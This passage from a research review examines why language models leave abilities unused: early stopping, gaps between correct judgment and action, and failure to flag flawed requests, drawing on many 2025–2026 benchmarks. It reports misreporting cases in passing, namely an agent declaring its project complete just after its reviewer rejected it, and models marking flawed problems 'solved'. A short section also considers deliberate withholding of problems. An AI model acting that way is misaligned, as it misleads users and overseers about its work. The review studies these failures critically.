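*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, using 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no pass mark, so an agent has to decide when its work is good enough. GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the allowed time on average, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86%, Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%, and a weak model called Inkling used 8%. In 91% of runs, the agent submitted its work before the time limit.

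They then gave Opus 5.5 the same tasks and tools but changed the time limit stated in the prompt. With eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is the estimated best achievable. No run reached its limit, and about four fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after roughly an hour.

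This is strong evidence that a current model can leave ability unused in a demanding task, because only the stated limit differed. It doesn't measure goal-directedness in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because nobody knows what Opus would score if it fully used its abilities. Even the eight-hour runs on the aircraft task weren't its best, since raising the limit to sixteen hours added another 10.8 points. Not all models respond this way. GLM-5.3 worked for the same time and got the same score on the aircraft task whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen.

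Stopping early doesn't always show a lack of effort, because an agent may not know what work remains. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, reports that 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. Only 3% of those agents had done nothing. They mainly failed to finish because they hadn't found the route to a solution, so telling them to try harder might not have helped. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a clearer case of stopping short, in which one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

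Many agents work too long on a task. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of failed runs ended because the agent was still working at the 90-minute limit. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in successful software repairs, a median of 35% to 60% of an agent's steps came after it had produced a correct repair. The agents spent most of those steps checking and exploring, and their later edits sometimes broke the repair.

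To be useful, extra effort also has to produce new information. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models wrote about exploring in 92% of their chains of thought and acted on that intention, but how strongly they intended to explore didn't predict how much they learned. Cole and colleagues found something similar when they gave agents an extra hour on finished work. They also told some agents to test each change on the available examples and keep the old version if nothing was better. These agents resubmitted their work unchanged 18% of the time, against 3% for the others, but scored no higher, probably because those examples didn't cover the conditions in the final evaluation.

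## From a correct judgment to the matching action

An agent that stops early may not have detected that work remained. In other cases, a model writes down the right judgment and then acts against it or doesn't act on it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this in the block world when it wrote that it should take more measurements and went on without them. If the sales manager's assistant writes that forty rows are copies and still adds them to the total, making it better at finding duplicates won't fix the error.

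To show a gap between judgment and action, researchers need evidence of the judgment that doesn't depend on the action. The judgment must also determine which action is right, and often it doesn't. An assistant might notice that forty rows repeat and conclude that a customer placed the same order twice. Counting both sets of rows would then give the wrong total but would be consistent with the assistant's conclusion. A study that records only whether a model noticed a problem can't distinguish a failure to act from a wrong choice of remedy.

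### Buttons with unknown payoffs

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between judging correctly and acting on that judgment, using a problem where the judgment does determine the action. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons. Each button gives a random number of points around its own average, which the player doesn't know. Pressing the button with the best results so far is a safe way to earn points, but pressing a less familiar one may reveal a better button.

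A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) balances the two by giving each button a score. In its common form, the score of button $a$ after $t$ presses is

$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average payoff so far and $N_a$ the number of times the player has pressed it. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliarity. Suppose that after 20 presses, green has paid 0.6 on average over ten presses and blue 0.3 over two. Green scores about 1.4 and blue about 2.0, so the algorithm presses blue. It tries any button that nobody has pressed yet before returning to the others.

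The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 presses. A rationale counted as correct if the model's own calculation gave the highest score to the button with the highest true score. The action counted as optimal if the model pressed that button, and as greedy if it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

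The rationales were correct 87% of the time. When they were correct, the model made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%, according to the paper's results section. The introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the optimal choice was clearly in the minority. By these definitions, the two choices can differ only when some button is still untried, so the model had often worked out that it should press a new button but pressed a familiar one instead.

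This is strong evidence of a gap because the algorithm leaves the model nothing to decide once it has the scores. But the evidence comes from one mid-sized model, and the researchers supplied the method, so it doesn't show whether the model would have thought of exploring on its own. In another test, software made the model try every button at the start. The 27B model then did almost as well as the algorithm, which suggests that it could choose well among buttons it had already tried and that its main problem was failing to explore.

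Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, on the two smaller Gemma 2 models. The models wrote their own reasoning, pressed buttons and received the payoffs as reward. After 30,000 updates, both scored closer to a player who always presses the best button. The share of buttons tried by the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters, also rose by 12 percentage points. Giving an extra point for pressing each untried button during training worked better, raising the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.

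The paper concludes that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the gap on the 27B model and trained the other two. Models that act on their reasoning more often would explore more, but so would models that had just learned to press new buttons regardless of their reasoning.

### Hidden trouble in a supply chain

Most jobs have no formula for the right action, and the agent may also be missing facts. Researchers then often compare the agent with a reference player, called an oracle, and treat the difference in results as the agent's failure. This is misleading if the oracle can see facts hidden from the agent. Suppose a port is about to close. An oracle that sees the port's true status orders goods by air a week early. The agent sees only slightly longer waiting times, doesn't order by air, and its warehouse runs empty. The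 difference in cost could mean that the agent didn't know the port was about to close, or that it knew and failed to order.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests an agent that manages orders for an electronics importer over 26 weeks, and includes an oracle that sees only what the agent sees. Six things can go wrong that the agent can't observe directly: demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. Each week the agent reads a dashboard of unreliable indicators, such as waiting times at the port and a supplier scorecard that always overstates the supplier's performance. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week, and each missed sale costs $20. The agent has to write down its reasons with every order, so each run produces 26 statements of what it thought was happening.

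The oracle uses the same dashboard to update the probability of each hidden problem by Bayes' rule. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the action from a short menu that is cheapest on average. A fixed script determines all the hidden events regardless of orders, so the agent and the oracle face the same closures and misleading signs.

Deb and Krishnan also ran a simple rule that tops up stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the signs. An agent's skill is its position between the rule and the oracle:

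$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{oracle}}},$$

where $C$ is the total cost. In one scenario, the rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's skill was 0.26. It captured about a quarter of the savings that the signs made possible. A negative score means that the agent would have saved money by following the rule.

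Two further measures use the agent's written statements. The detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the agent's first mention of it. The knowing-doing rate counts only the weeks in which the agent correctly named a current problem, and is the share of those weeks in which stock ran out. The table gives the results for four models over 50 scenarios.

| Model | Problems detected | Average lag (weeks) | Average skill | Stock ran out, problem named | Stock ran out, problem not named |
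|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week they began. But Grok and DeepSeek, which named them fastest, did worse on average than a rule that ignores problems. Deb and Krishnan conclude that current agents fail mainly at control, meaning what they do about a problem, rather than at perceiving it.

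The knowing-doing rate is weaker evidence than the skill scores. Every model ran out of stock more often in the weeks when it named a problem than in the weeks when it missed one, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to handle. A model may also run out because of an order placed weeks earlier. The rate also doesn't account for overspending. In scenarios with a long port blockage, for example, models ran out in 34% to 43% of correctly diagnosed weeks, and Grok had the lowest rate despite its negative skill score.

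In two runs, the models identified the disruption correctly, but one then ordered too little and the other too much. In the scenario where Claude's skill was 0.26, it recognised that the port was congested and cut back its orders. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit, even though the congestion was delaying them. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared. In another scenario, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although weekly demand was about 20 and 117 units were already on their way. Its skill in that run was −1.45.

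Neither run looks like the bandit result, because Claude's action matched its explanation for not ordering. It diagnosed the problem correctly but was wrong about what to do, like an assistant that finds repeated rows and mistakes them for a second order. Deb and Krishnan designed these blockages so that the intuitive response, waiting for the port to clear, is the expensive one. A model that makes this mistake needs better planning more than it needs to act on what it already thinks.

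Doing nothing about a known problem can also be sensible. In 87% of the scenarios with a price spike, GPT-5.4 never locked in a freight rate, and in 63% of those with defective batches, it never ordered an inspection, even though it mentioned these problems. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to make enough use of the available remedies. But GPT-5.4 had the highest average skill, so some of those remedies may not have been worth their price.

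The detection figures probably overstate how well the models detect problems, because they leave out false alarms. A language model graded which problems each statement named, but agents weren't penalized for naming problems in calm weeks. An agent that reported problems too readily might also spend too much on protection, and the researchers think this overspending is how Grok and DeepSeek lost money. They checked for this in Claude's nine worst scenarios and found that about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption. They report no such check for Grok or DeepSeek.

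The paper discloses that the oracle knows the exact probabilities behind the simulation, such as the chance that congestion lasts another week, while the agents got only a description in words. An agent may therefore identify the congestion correctly and still misjudge how long it will last, so part of the gap between the agents and the oracle is due to missing information. This objection applies less to the comparison with the simple rule, which is also the more damaging comparison for Grok and DeepSeek. Each model played each scenario only once, but the differences in average skill are large.

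### Judging that a task needs a tool

Tool calls allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask which tools a task needs and then see which ones the agent calls. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks require tools, such as finding today's weather. Others, such as translation, need only the model's own abilities, although tools are available. The rest combine both, such as a request for the capital of France and the weather there.

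In one condition, the model received the task and a list of tools, and marked each tool as essential or not without carrying out the task. In a separate conversation, it received the task with the tools available and chose what to do. The researchers sorted every case by whether the judgment and the action were each right. The table shows the percentage of cases in each category for three models.

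| Model | Tools needed? | Both right | Only judgment right | Only action right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Yes | 53.2 | 43.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Yes | 92.2 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 71.9 | 20.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | No | 6.3 | 1.8 | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | No | 4.8 | 19.9 | 13.6 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 55.3 | 38.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

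Li and colleagues measure the gap as the share of cases where only the judgment was right minus the share where only the action was right. On tasks that needed tools, the gap was 42.58 points for Qwen3-235B Instruct, which answers directly, and 1.96 for Qwen3-235B Thinking, which reasons first. They infer that reasoning helps a model turn a correct judgment into the matching tool call. But the two are separately released models, so other differences in their training could have contributed to the result.

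The Instruct model may not have been exercising much judgment. It correctly judged 97% of the tasks that needed tools but only 8% of those that didn't, marking at least one tool as essential in the other 92%. It seems to have called tools essential almost regardless of the task, and this counted as knowing when the task did need them. In the terms used earlier for planted errors, its response threshold was very low.

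GPT-5, from 2025, is a better case because it could clearly distinguish the two kinds of task, judging more than 90% of each correctly. Yet in 39% of the tasks that needed no tools, it marked no tool as essential and then called at least one. In 74% of the mixed tasks, its judgment was right but its action was wrong, and in 1% the reverse was true, a gap of 72.55 points. GPT-5.5, from 2026, had a gap of 55.98 points on the same tasks. So reasoning models don't generally have small gaps, and the Qwen result holds only for tasks where every part of the work requires a tool.

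Some of these mismatches may be harmless. The judging prompt told the model to reject a tool if the model's own abilities were enough, while the working prompt contained only the task and didn't ask it to avoid unnecessary calls. A person who can add up a bill in her head may still use a calculator without contradicting herself. Researchers could find out how much of the gap comes from the missing instruction by adding it to the working prompt.

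Leaving out a necessary tool is more serious, since a model that doesn't look up today's weather has to guess it. In 21% of the tasks that required tools, GPT-5 left out at least one tool it had marked as essential. The figure was lower for two newer models, at 9% for GPT-5.5 and 5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The paper's gap is the difference between the share of cases where only the judgment is right and the share where only the action is right, so it can hide a lot of error. In the mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of zero because both shares were 4.89%, but it got both the judgment and the action wrong in 89% of cases. The shares for all four outcomes (both right, only the judgment right, only the action right, and both wrong) are more informative than the gap alone.

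Some evidence also suggests a mismatch inside the network. Deb and Krishnan describe a study in which Cheng and colleagues used probes on models' internal states to detect whether a model represented a tool as needed and whether it was going to call one. The probes could detect both, but the two patterns diverged in the later layers.

### Naming the right treatment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, looked for the gap within single answers about cancer care. They gave nine models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, 2,005 decisions drawn from American treatment guidelines and published cases of colorectal cancer. A program that used no language model compared each answer with the reference answer and searched the model's reasoning for the correct next step. In 3.1% to 9.1% of decisions, depending on the model,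 the reasoning contained that step but the final answer wasn't fully correct.

Most of these cases arose in two situations. In the first, the guideline allowed several treatments, and the model listed the right one but asked for more information instead of choosing. In the second, the choice depended on several test results. The model identified the decisive result, such as a mutation that rules out a drug, but still presented several treatments side by side.

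Zhang and colleagues call these failures of decision rather than of knowledge, but listing the right option isn't the same as judging it to be right. A student who writes "it could be A, B or C" when the answer is B has narrowed the question down without answering it. The same search would find more correct steps in the reasoning of a model that lists more options, whether or not it can identify the best one. Counting how often the reasoning mentions a particular wrong option would be a useful control. Two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of the program's verdicts that they reviewed, but they were checking whether it had graded the answers properly, not whether the reasoning had endorsed the correct step.

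The differences between models fit this reading. Cautious models had the largest gaps between naming a step and choosing one, with Qwen 3.6-Plus at 9.1% and GLM-5 at 8.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, but it was also the least accurate on the guideline items, getting 15.8% fully right. It made a premature or unsafe commitment in 20.9% of them, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven more cautious models. Gemini's gap was small because it usually chose a step, though often the wrong one.

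This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that training with better-designed rewards could turn these cases into correct answers without adding medical knowledge. Such training would work for a model that had identified the right treatment but did not recommend it. But a model that was undecided between three treatments would need a better way of choosing, and rewarding it for committing to one could make it more like Gemini.

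Even if every case was a true knowing-doing gap, most failures had other causes. Qwen 3.6-Plus got roughly 69% of all items wrong or only partly right, and the possible gap cases, at 9.1% of all items, were about an eighth of those failures. The models did worst when they had to recognise that a patient belonged under a different part of the guideline, and none got more than about a fifth of those items right.

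### Predicting what a mistaken person will do

A model can also state a fact about someone else and then fail to use it in its next answer. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Explicit theory of mind is recognising a person's mental state, and applied theory of mind is using that knowledge, for instance to predict what the person will do.

SimpleToM, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses short stories to test whether models can infer what a person knows and apply that to the person's actions. In such a story, a shopper might pick up a sealed box of cereal that has beetles inside and walk to the till. The model answers one question about whether she knows about the beetles and another about whether she will pay for the box or report it. For a third question, the story adds that she paid, and the model judges whether that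 was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers. The shopper can't see into the box, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know about the beetles, she will pay, and paying was reasonable.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave SimpleToM to three small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time, but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly only 26.2% of the time. Its overall score of 51.5% averages these results, so it doesn't show how much they differ.

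The second question may be harder because it requires both the belief and some everyday knowledge of how people act on beliefs. Saxena and colleagues consider two possible explanations. The model may lack the necessary reasoning ability, or it may have that ability but not use it under an ordinary prompt.

Difficulty alone can't explain the scores, however. With two options, a model that guessed because the question was too hard would be right about half the time, and Llama scored far below that. GPT-oss-20B, from 2025, judged behaviour correctly in only 3.1% of cases. Scores this low mean that something consistently drew the models towards the wrong answer. They probably based their answers on what the reader knows, that the box has beetles in it, rather than on what the shopper knows.

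The researchers tried several kinds of help. They reminded the model of the character's mental state, or gave it a worked example in the prompt, which was a related question from the same family of stories with its answer. They also trained the model for a few steps on such examples, then undid the training before the next question. The table gives Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour.

| Help given | Behaviour predicted correctly |
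|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Extra training | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Worked example | 66.0% |
| Reminder and extra training | 69.7% |

The reminder alone closed about half of the 70.5-point gap between recognising the mental state and predicting the behaviour. Llama could already identify that state almost perfectly, so this half of the gap apparently came from failing to use a fact it knew. This resembles the experiment described at the start, in which researchers supplied the results of earlier steps by hand. The other half remained even when Llama was reminded of the belief. Llama may have had trouble working out what follows from the belief, or the beetles may still have influenced its answer.

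Help that improved answers to one question didn't always improve answers to the next. The worked example that raised Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0% lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught Llama to reason from the character's point of view, both should have risen. It may have worked as a hint about which answer to give, one that suited only the prediction question. Saxena and colleagues accept that an improvement with help doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that a failure to improve doesn't prove that it lacked the ability.

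The gap also depends heavily on the test. It ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 points across the three models on SimpleToM, and from −0.8 to 8.5 points on OpenToM. On DynToM, where characters' mental states change over time, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.3 points higher on questions about how those states change than on questions about what they are. Unlike SimpleToM, OpenToM and DynToM don't include matched questions about a single story, so the differences partly reflect which questions their designers wrote.

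A version of the story with a transparent box would help separate the explanations. The shopper would see the beetles, and the model would still have to predict whether she pays or reports them. Getting nearly all of those predictions right would show that the model can predict how people act on what they believe, and that its failures with the sealed box come from using knowledge the shopper doesn't have.

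## Why abilities go unused, and what brings them out

Reminding Llama what the shopper knew closed only about half of its gap, so that failure probably had more than one cause. The other failures described so far may also have more than one. Some explanations concern where a model goes wrong and others concern why, so several can fit one case. The most useful evidence comes from tests where the explanations predict different results.

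### Training that rewards an answer

Post-training rewards replies that get good ratings, and replies that do what the user asked usually get them. A model could learn from this to accept requests as written, even when it can detect a problem with them. Such a model should find the problem when a question points to it. It should also mention more problems when told that correctness matters more than compliance, and fewer after extra training that rewards only answering the request.

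Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested the first two predictions with 654 requests about images. Each request looks reasonable until the model compares it with the picture. The requests contain four kinds of hidden problem:

- The object is absent. The user asks for the frying pan on the front burner to be washed, but there is no pan on the stove.
- The request is ambiguous. The user wants "the computer" put away, and the picture shows two laptops.
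- The picture contradicts itself. The user asks for the brand of a lipstick whose page title says MAC and whose image says Petansy.
- The task is impossible or harmful. The user wants a marble statue cleaned with the tools shown, which are vinegar and steel wool.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 received each request on its own. In a separate test, they answered a yes-or-no question about the relevant kind of problem, such as whether the object was in the scene. The researchers also tried giving the models a cautious persona, allowing them to ask a clarifying question, and requiring them to ask one. The table shows the percentage of problems each model recognised, except in the persona column, which shows the change in percentage points from the request alone.

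| Model | Request alone | Asked about the problem | Change with cautious persona | Allowed to ask a question | Required to ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5 | 83.5 | +14.8 | 32.8 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 65.1 | +15.2 | 58.2 | 96.3 |
| o4-mini | 34.7 | 90.7 | −4.9 | 35.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 62.6 | +9.3 | 60.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.8 | 63.8 | +7.0 | 57.0 | 92.0 |
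| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 43.0 | +0.3 | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2 | 38.8 | +10.4 | 25.2 | 49.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5 | 46.6 | +8.9 | 80.3 | 66.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 16.7 | 61.2 | +6.3 | 11.5 | 46.9 |

Every model did better when a question pointed to the problem, but the yes-or-no scores should be interpreted cautiously. Every request was flawed, so the right answer was always "no" for absent objects and impossible tasks, and always "yes" for ambiguity and contradictions. A model that said "no" to everything would get the first two kinds right and the other two wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came close to this pattern, scoring 96% on absent objects and 3% on contradictions. GPT-4o scored 90% on absent objects but only 29% on contradictions, slightly below the 32% of contradictions it had pointed out without being asked.

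The results for o3 and o4-mini are more convincing because both scored at least 75% on all four kinds, which a habit of saying "yes" or "no" could not produce. A tendency to treat every picture as if it had a problem could still explain these scores, and the study included no problem-free requests that would rule this out.

The persona tests compliance more directly. It is an instruction to put correctness above compliance, even if that means questioning the request or pointing out potential issues. With it, GPT-4o and o3 each gained about 15 points, but o3 remained far below its score on the direct questions. o4-mini pointed out many more impossible tasks, but the share of contradictions it pointed out fell by 28 points. Because the instruction refers to potential issues, it also hints that there may be some, so not all of the gains can count as evidence about compliance.

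Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the third prediction in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. They trained models by reinforcement learning on complete problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and then tested them on problems that lacked a necessary fact. Their score is highest when a model asks for the missing fact and lowest when it silently makes one up. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 after training, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 29.2 to 5.3. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 3.3 to 6.2, but it had started too low to fall much.

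The training doesn't seem to have simply made the models answer everything. On another set of unanswerable problems, Qwen3-8B's main score fell from 33.5 to 8.8, but its score on a separate measure that counts only abstention barely changed, from 72.6 to 74.1. The model apparently gave fewer of the more useful responses, such as asking for the missing fact or giving a formula with an unknown in it. The Qwen models had already been through supervised training, and the answer-only reward may have undone some of what they learned there.

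### Reluctance to raise a false alarm

A model may notice signs of a problem but respond only when they are strong. If so, it should raise very few false alarms without being told to check, and telling it to check should increase both its detections and its false alarms. The models in *RPCBench* fit this explanation, since they missed about half of the flaws but hardly ever criticised a sound request. So does the model that began disputing more than half of all sound questions once it was prompted to challenge premises.

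But a model can catch flaws and still raise few false alarms. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The sound version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the reading in the flawed version shows the end moving down. The prompt didn't warn of flaws, and each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

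Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three. False alarms were rare for all five models, so the older ones didn't avoid false alarms by missing more flaws. Only gpt-oss-120b had many false alarms. It rejected 14 sound problems and 10 flawed ones, each time citing the difficulty of calculating by hand.

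In a later test, Yang and Wang replaced the answer option "cannot solve" with "flawed" for four models from one provider, and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer sound ones. A lower threshold for rejecting problems would produce roughly this pattern, but the extra work of looking for a defect could also have distracted the models from the solution.

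### A missing cue

A model may also fail because nothing in the task prompts it to look for a problem. If so, a cue should help even if it doesn't mention compliance, and without the cue, the problem should be missing from both the model's reasoning and its answer. The sentence about a YouTube channel's incentives was such a cue, and it added no facts.

Letting a model ask clarifying questions can also bring out unused abilities. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, GPT-4o asked a question 52% of the time when the prompt allowed it, and the share of problems it recognised rose by 23 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 asked only 14% of the time and barely improved, although 99% of its questions were relevant. InternVL asked in 91% of cases, which may reflect caution or just a habit of asking. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a gain for all nine models, but it calculates Phi-3.5-Vision's gain from another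 model's baseline. Phi-3.5-Vision's score fell from 16.7% to 11.5%.

When the prompt required a question, all five larger models scored above 90%. Requiring a question is a much stronger cue, since the model must then look for something unclear. It also makes the test easier to pass, and the judge, another language model, agreed less closely with human experts about these questions (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about ordinary replies (0.94).

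GPT-4o's results suggest that the judge was sometimes too lenient. A score of 96.3% means GPT-4o failed on at most 24 of 654 requests, so the judge must have accepted its questions for at least 248 of the 272 contradictions. Yet GPT-4o recognised only 29% of them when asked directly whether there was a contradiction. Either the yes-or-no question badly understated its ability to detect contradictions, or the judge accepted questions that were relevant by luck. For example, "Do you want the brand in the page title?" is relevant to the lipstick page even if the model never compared the title with the image.

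Cues may also have helped the models in the engineering test. A status line with the option "cannot solve" indicates that some problems can't be solved, and most real requests include no such line.

### Leaving the problem out of the answer

Sometimes the model notices the problem but still fails when it writes the answer. DeepSeek-R1 did this with the yarn, and the seven models whose reasoning was readable in *RPCBench* did it with 27% of the flaws they had noticed. To look for the same failure with pictures, Yan and colleagues asked models to write their thoughts and final answer in separate tags, then scored each part separately.

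GPT-4o recognised 40.9% of the problems in its thoughts and 17.7% in its answers. The other four larger models had gaps of 15 to 18 percentage points. The four small models had almost no gap because they recognised few problems in either place. Yan and colleagues conclude that the stronger models suppress what they notice, probably because training favours compliance.

The tags may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. GPT-4o pointed out 32% of the lipstick and similar contradictions in an ordinary reply. With the tags, it mentioned 44% in its thoughts but only 7% in its answer. After a request for a brand, a model could take the label "answer" to mean that only a brand name belongs there. GPT-4o had also already written its warning a few lines above, where anyone reading the whole reply would see it.

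The engineering problems show the same thing in models from 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems, but all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected version and still marked the original as "solved". An engineer reading the gauge reply would learn that the reading was inconsistent and get the right solution without using that reading, which is arguably better than a refusal, but a program that reads only the status would miss the flaw. Five of the 11 corrections appeared only in the prose, outside the structured part of the reply.

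Language models made these classifications, and no human checked them, although Yang and Wang separately confirmed the corrections by comparing the numbers in the replies with known solutions. If the finding holds, a form with its own field for warnings would be an easy partial remedy, because it would let a model report the flaw without having to choose between solving the problem and rejecting it.

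### Training for short answers

Developers may train models to be brief because users like short replies and long ones cost more to produce. If that training makes models check less, they should catch more flaws when they write more. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models did make them report more flaws on PCBench.

Other results suggest that rewarding brevity in training isn't why models fail to check their input. DeepSeek-R1 wrote at length about flawed problems but named few of the flaws, so it wasn't held back by short answers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, most models scored lower when asked to think step by step. A proper test would train two copies of one model, reward only one of them for brevity, and compare how often each checks its input. None of these experiments did that, so they can't establish whether rewarding brevity is a cause.

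### An ability that was never there

An instruction that seems to bring out an ability can also make the task easier by removing a step from it. A model that is asked whether a frying pan is in the picture only has to look for one, but to point out unprompted that the pan is missing, it first has to realize that it should check.

A model that lacks an ability entirely should fail even when a question points to the flaw. The smallest models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* partly fit this pattern, since three of the four scored below 50% on the direct questions and none exceeded 67% when they had to ask a question. GPT-4o may also have lacked some of the ability to spot contradictions.

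On 14 of the 30 flawed engineering problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a check that exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, it noted that a lifted end would show zero or upward movement, then took the false downward reading as confirmation that the end had stayed in contact. Telling the model to check wouldn't obviously help on these problems, because it had already run the checks.

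A lack of skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain why models fail to reject flawed problems. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the 25 ordinary mechanics problems than GPT-5.5 did (19 versus 16), but it rejected only 7 of the 30 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

### Withholding on purpose

Lastly, a model could notice a problem and deliberately hide it because a worse result serves some aim of its own. If so, for tasks of equal difficulty, its silence should depend on what it stands to gain and whether it expects anyone to find out. The omissions described here don't need this explanation. In most of them, the model wrote the flaw down in text that the researchers could read, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it. Models may still withhold problems deliberately in other cases, but an omission alone isn't enough to establish a motive.

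### Training models to raise problems

If models fail to point out errors because of how they were trained, different training should change that. In *Mis-prompt*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 15,000 flawed questions for this purpose. One asks which two municipalities besides Cerdido make up Ortegal, a district in Spain, but Ortegal has four municipalities. GPT-4o named two others without pointing out the error, and one of them isn't in the district.

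The benchmark scores four tasks that the prompt doesn't mention: detecting that the question contains an error, identifying the error, correcting it and guiding the user towards a better question. Detection was easiest for the 13 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, and accurate correction was hardest. The researchers then tried giving models one or three worked examples, asking them to reason step by step, and fine-tuning them (training them further on examples of good responses). The table gives the average score over the four tasks for three of the models.

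| Model | No help | One example | Three examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 70.2 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.2 | 62.7 | 66.4 | 72.6 | 89.6 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 33.6 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 68.8 | 89.1 |

One example can't teach a model much about geography or logic, so the jump in the second column suggests that the models already had a good deal of the ability. But these figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a model catches with the share of its complaints that are justified:

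$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

The test set had equal numbers of flawed and sound questions, so a program that called every question flawed would score 67 for detection. Without help, the best model, Claude 3.5, scored 64. With one example, Qwen reached 70 and Yi 68. These scores are close to 67, so the gains could come mostly from calling more questions flawed.

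Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Qwen's detection score of 97.9 means it wrongly flagged at most about 4% of the sound questions. However, the sound questions came from an existing quiz collection, while GPT-4o wrote the flawed ones to a specification, so a fine-tuned model could have learned to tell the two styles apart. The engineering study rules out that shortcut because its sound and flawed versions differ in a single detail.

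Zeng, Feng and colleagues also give models credit for comments that many users wouldn't want. About a fifth of their flawed questions contain only a mistake in spelling, grammar or punctuation. GPT-4o almost always answered these without mentioning the mistake, which the benchmark scores as a failure. A model trained to do well on these questions would correct users' punctuation before answering them.

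Tong and colleagues used rewards instead of model answers. They removed or blurred a necessary fact in about 30% of the training problems and scored each response to those problems by what it did:

| Response to a missing fact | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | 1.0 |
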